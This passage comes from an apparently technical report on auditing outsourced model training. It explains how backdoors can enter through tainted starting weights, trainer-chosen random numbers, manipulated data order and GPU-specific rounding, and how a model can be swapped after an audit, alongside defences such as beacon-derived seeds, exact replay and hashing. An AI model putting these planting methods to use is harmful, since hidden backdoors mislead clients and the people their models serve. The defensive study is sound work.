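The defender still needs examples correctly labelled as triggers, and finding the first ones may be the hardest part. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors that enter through direct changes to the weights, the randomness of training, or training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret rule. An exact replay closes the first of these gaps by ruling out undeclared changes to the weights, but the randomness needs a separate remedy.

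### Tainted starting weights and code

Many outsourced jobs fine-tune an existing model, and any backdoor in that model predates the replay. Fine-tuning may remove it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data reduced a backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, but this took about 100,000 examples, and many fine-tuning jobs use far fewer.

An attacker can make a backdoor much harder to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. If the whole model were protected this way, a client would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker would want to protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

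One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a component to the network that checks the input for a valid digital signature and overrides the normal output when it finds one. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with all the weights. They report that most natural versions of this backdoor survive further gradient descent.

Someone who studied the architecture might notice the extra component, since it isn't disguised in this construction, but a client who lets the trainer write the model code may never look. Jia and colleagues exclude backdoors in the architecture, software and hardware from their detection method. A replay that runs the trainer's code will reproduce backdoors in the architecture and software.

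To keep the trainer from tampering with the starting weights, the client can get them directly from their publisher and put their hash in the declared procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes this step in a protocol that publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and the settings. A hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how they were trained. To check that, the client needs a base model whose training other people can replay, such as OPEN-1B. The chain of replays then goes back to the network's random initial weights.

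### Random numbers chosen by the trainer

In some of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The main example uses a method called random Fourier features, which produces a classifier with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the random values from a slightly different distribution, with a pattern that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to an input $x$ then shifts every angle by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the whole sum, so a refused loan becomes an approved one.

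Telling these values apart from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems like those behind post-quantum cryptography, so the backdoor stays hidden even if the client receives all the random numbers along with the finished model. A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

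Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer could prove it ran exactly the right algorithm on the right data and still deliver a model with a backdoor, if nobody had certified the randomness. Replay has the same weakness, because an auditor who uses the trainer's random numbers will get the same weights, bit for bit, including any backdoor.

The result doesn't yet extend to ordinary deep learning, where training changes every layer, and it is an open question whether these two backdoors can survive that. They are also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

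The trainer also needs control over individual random numbers. If the declared procedure names a standard generator and the trainer picks only a 32-bit seed, it can choose among only 4.3 billion lists of numbers. Even if half of all random vectors fit the secret pattern, only about one in $10^{30}$ lists of 100 vectors would fit it throughout. A client should therefore insist on a seed and refuse a file of supposedly random starting weights. If the trainer picks the seed, it could still try several and keep the model it likes best, much as it could choose among rounding outcomes.

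Statistical tests of random numbers cannot replace control over their source. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that altered a random number generator to undermine a method for measuring a model's robustness. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings.

The generator may also be compromised without the trainer's knowledge. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found machine-learning software that takes its seed from a fixed string or the system clock, and warned that an attacker could tamper with a library that supplies random numbers. An auditor should check for such tampering by using an independently written version of the same generator, which has to return the same numbers.

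### Harmful data order

Even clean data can do damage in the wrong order. Suppose training starts from weights $\theta_0$ and processes batch $A$, then batch $B$, with learning rate $\eta$. To a good approximation, the new weights are

$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \eta\,(\nabla L_A + \nabla L_B) + \eta^2 H_B \nabla L_A$$

where $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ are the gradients at $\theta_0$ and $H_B$ describes how the loss on batch $B$ curves. If $B$ comes first, the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_A \nabla L_B$. The difference is small for one pair of batches, but an attacker who controls the order can make many such differences push in the same direction.

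In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) lowered an image classifier's test accuracy from 90.5% to 78–80% by rearranging the training batches, and to at most 31% by also moving images between batches. On a news classification task, however, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect.

The attacker also planted backdoors without adding or altering any training images, by filling some batches with clean images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's chosen label, using the best average among three batch sizes.

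| Trigger | Attacker can see the model | Attacker cannot see the model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern over the whole image | 91% | 68% |
| Nine white lines | 34% | 18% |

Without an attack, the figure was about 10%, and with ordinary poisoned images it was over 99%. Results for the flag-like pattern varied a lot between target labels. In the most successful setting, accuracy on clean images fell by only about one percentage point, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the attack. Besides reordering the data, the method can repeat some images and omit others, so a rule that every example must appear exactly once per epoch would block this version.

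Later work suggests that order alone can matter even more. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small network on modular arithmetic and changed only the order of the examples. The network reached 99.5% test accuracy within 660 epochs with each of two fixed orders, but was still at 0.30% after 5,000 epochs when the examples were reshuffled every epoch. One of the fixed orders was itself random, so the declared procedure should also specify whether the data are reshuffled each epoch. This is one researcher's result on one artificial task, and it doesn't involve a backdoor. LeDoux argues that such effects would escape any audit of the data's content alone.

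A replay exposes a harmful data order if the auditor computes the order from the agreed seed, because any rearrangement causes a mismatch, but if the auditor takes the order from the trainer's log, the replay reproduces the attack. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

### Seeds that the trainer cannot choose

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the randomness. The client can supply it, the trainer can prove that it sampled correctly, or several servers can generate it jointly, as long as at least one of them is honest. Most clients will find it easiest to send the seed after the trainer has committed to everything it was allowed to choose.

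A seed from the client won't convince outsiders, such as a regulator or the client's own customers, who may suspect the client of planting a backdoor. They can rely on public randomness instead:

1. The parties publish a statement $S$ with hashes of the data, code, settings and any pretrained weights.
2. They wait for a randomness beacon to publish its next value $R$.
3. Everyone computes the seed as $H(S \,\|\, R)$.
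4. The agreed generator turns the seed into starting weights, data order and dropout patterns.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) attributes this formula to NIST's beacon project, which describes it as a way to select records for an audit. The trainer can't search for a favourable seed because $R$ doesn't exist until $S$ is fixed.

An earlier scheme, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), is weaker in this respect. It derives the seed from hashes of all the training examples and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of the data changes the starting weights and the whole data order, which makes it very hard to claim a different dataset later. But the trainer can still try 4.3 billion numbers, and if it also supplies the data, it can get more attempts by adding a space to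 a document.

As with random audits, each job may have only one registration, and a restart after a crash must use the same seed. A trainer who wants to try five seeds and keep the best model should say so in $S$, along with the test for choosing it.

Public randomness doesn't remove poisoned examples from the data. It may even help the attacker, because Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run, as they are in a random order. A new seed doesn't change pretrained weights either. Choi and colleagues can't apply their method to reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist when the run starts, but the parties could still use a public seed to sample the model's outputs.

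According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a more serious limitation is that these remedies work only when the trainer supplies computing power and nothing else. A client who also needs the trainer's expertise has to accept choices about data, architecture and settings that it may not be able to judge.

### Weights that behave differently on different GPUs

A model can also pass its tests on one GPU and misbehave on another. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen image, which contains no trigger, gets the right label on one GPU and a wrong one on another because the GPUs round differently. A company that investigates the error on its development machine may therefore find nothing unusual.

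The experiments covered three vision models, three number formats (FP32, FP16 and BF16) and five NVIDIA devices: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and a virtual slice of an A100. For each pair of devices, the researchers attacked 100 randomly chosen images. With one exception, the average success rate for each device was 94–100% in FP32 and at least 99.75% in the 16-bit formats. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

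The exception was ResNet-18 on the A100 and its virtual slice, where the attack never worked in FP32 because both devices computed exactly the same bits. On the other two models, the software layer that creates the slice alone made the results differ, so specifying the same chip doesn't always guarantee the same behaviour.

The attacker can also target a single GPU, so that the image gets a wrong label there and the right one on all the others. The attack still succeeded in 64–99% of these cases. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images per model and then collapsed. The tests included no language models.

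Möller and colleagues tried several defences. The table shows how many backdoors still worked.

| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the FP32 model in mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning on clean data | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Changing the batch size nearly eliminated some backdoors but left others working almost every time. Adding noise to the image helped only when the noise was more than about a thousand times the smallest possible change in a number. The researchers recommend fine-tuning.

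If the trainer had altered such weights in an undeclared update, a replay with exact comparison would expose them, because their hash would no longer match the honest result. A tolerance check might miss them, since the changes barely affect the model's normal performance. Neither Möller and colleagues nor OVIG's developers tested this case. Hiding the backdoor in the starting weights would rarely work, because a few steps of honest training remove it. The trainer would have to add it at or near the end, so the client should make sure the audit includes the last step and the delivered weights.

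Fine-tuning the model after an audit changes its hash, so the client has to declare and check the fine-tuning steps as well.

Reproducible inference removes the hardware trigger if it gives identical bits on every type of GPU the client uses, which batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee. Even then, the chosen image lies so close to the boundary between two labels that the new arithmetic may put it on the wrong side on every machine. The backdoor then becomes an ordinary error, which anyone can find by testing that image on any machine.

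A client who keeps the normal software should at least test with the GPU type, number format and batch size used in production. Hawkeye, the CPU program by Badash and colleagues, can't yet help an auditor without that GPU investigate a suspicious prediction, because it doesn't cover the convolutions in these vision models.

### Swapping the model after the audit

An audit covers one set of weights. A trainer could pass it with a clean model and then deliver a different one. The client can prevent this by hashing the delivered weights and comparing the result with the audited final state. If the trainer's commitment covers the whole training state, the client also needs Merkle proofs that the weights belong to it. Any later change, such as compressing the model or merging it with another, produces new weights that the audit doesn't cover.

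The check is harder if the trainer keeps the weights and only answers requests. A published hash identifies the model the trainer promised to run but doesn't prove that the trainer is running it. Badash and colleagues mention a provider that saves money by serving a smaller model. A dishonest provider could also use the audited model for nearly all requests and a backdoored one for a few selected customers.

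The client can record inputs and outputs and have an auditor recompute some of the answers from the audited weights. This requires reproducible inference and a record of the server's settings. If the auditor checks a random 1% of the answers, a provider that substitutes another model for 500 of them gets caught 99.3% of the time. If it does so for a single loan application, the chance of catching it is 1%. Attestation could cover every answer if the client trusts the hardware. The safest option is to download the weights and run them elsewhere.

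### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor who replays the training sees the data and the weights. Srivastava and colleagues also have the trainer hand over the settings, the architecture and the randomness. If the data are medical records, each additional trainer or committee member is another organisation that could leak them.

Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes leave the trainer's premises before the checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, also requires a low risk of leaking weights, data and settings, and has both sides securely check a hashed training record together. An isolated cluster works for a small fine-tuning job, but it must have suitable GPUs, and it would be very expensive for a large run.

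Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid disclosing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers a private mode in which the random value that selects the batches stays secret. This protects the data but weakens the defence against a trainer who chooses the data order, unless the protocol stops the trainer from trying several secret values. A proof about hidden data doesn't show that the data are clean, so somebody the client trusts still has to examine them.

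The owner could instead reveal a small part of the dataset. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, the owner commits to private data and a public beacon later selects the records to reveal. This can give a fair picture of what the dataset mostly contains, but a small sample will usually miss a few hundred poisoned documents among a million.
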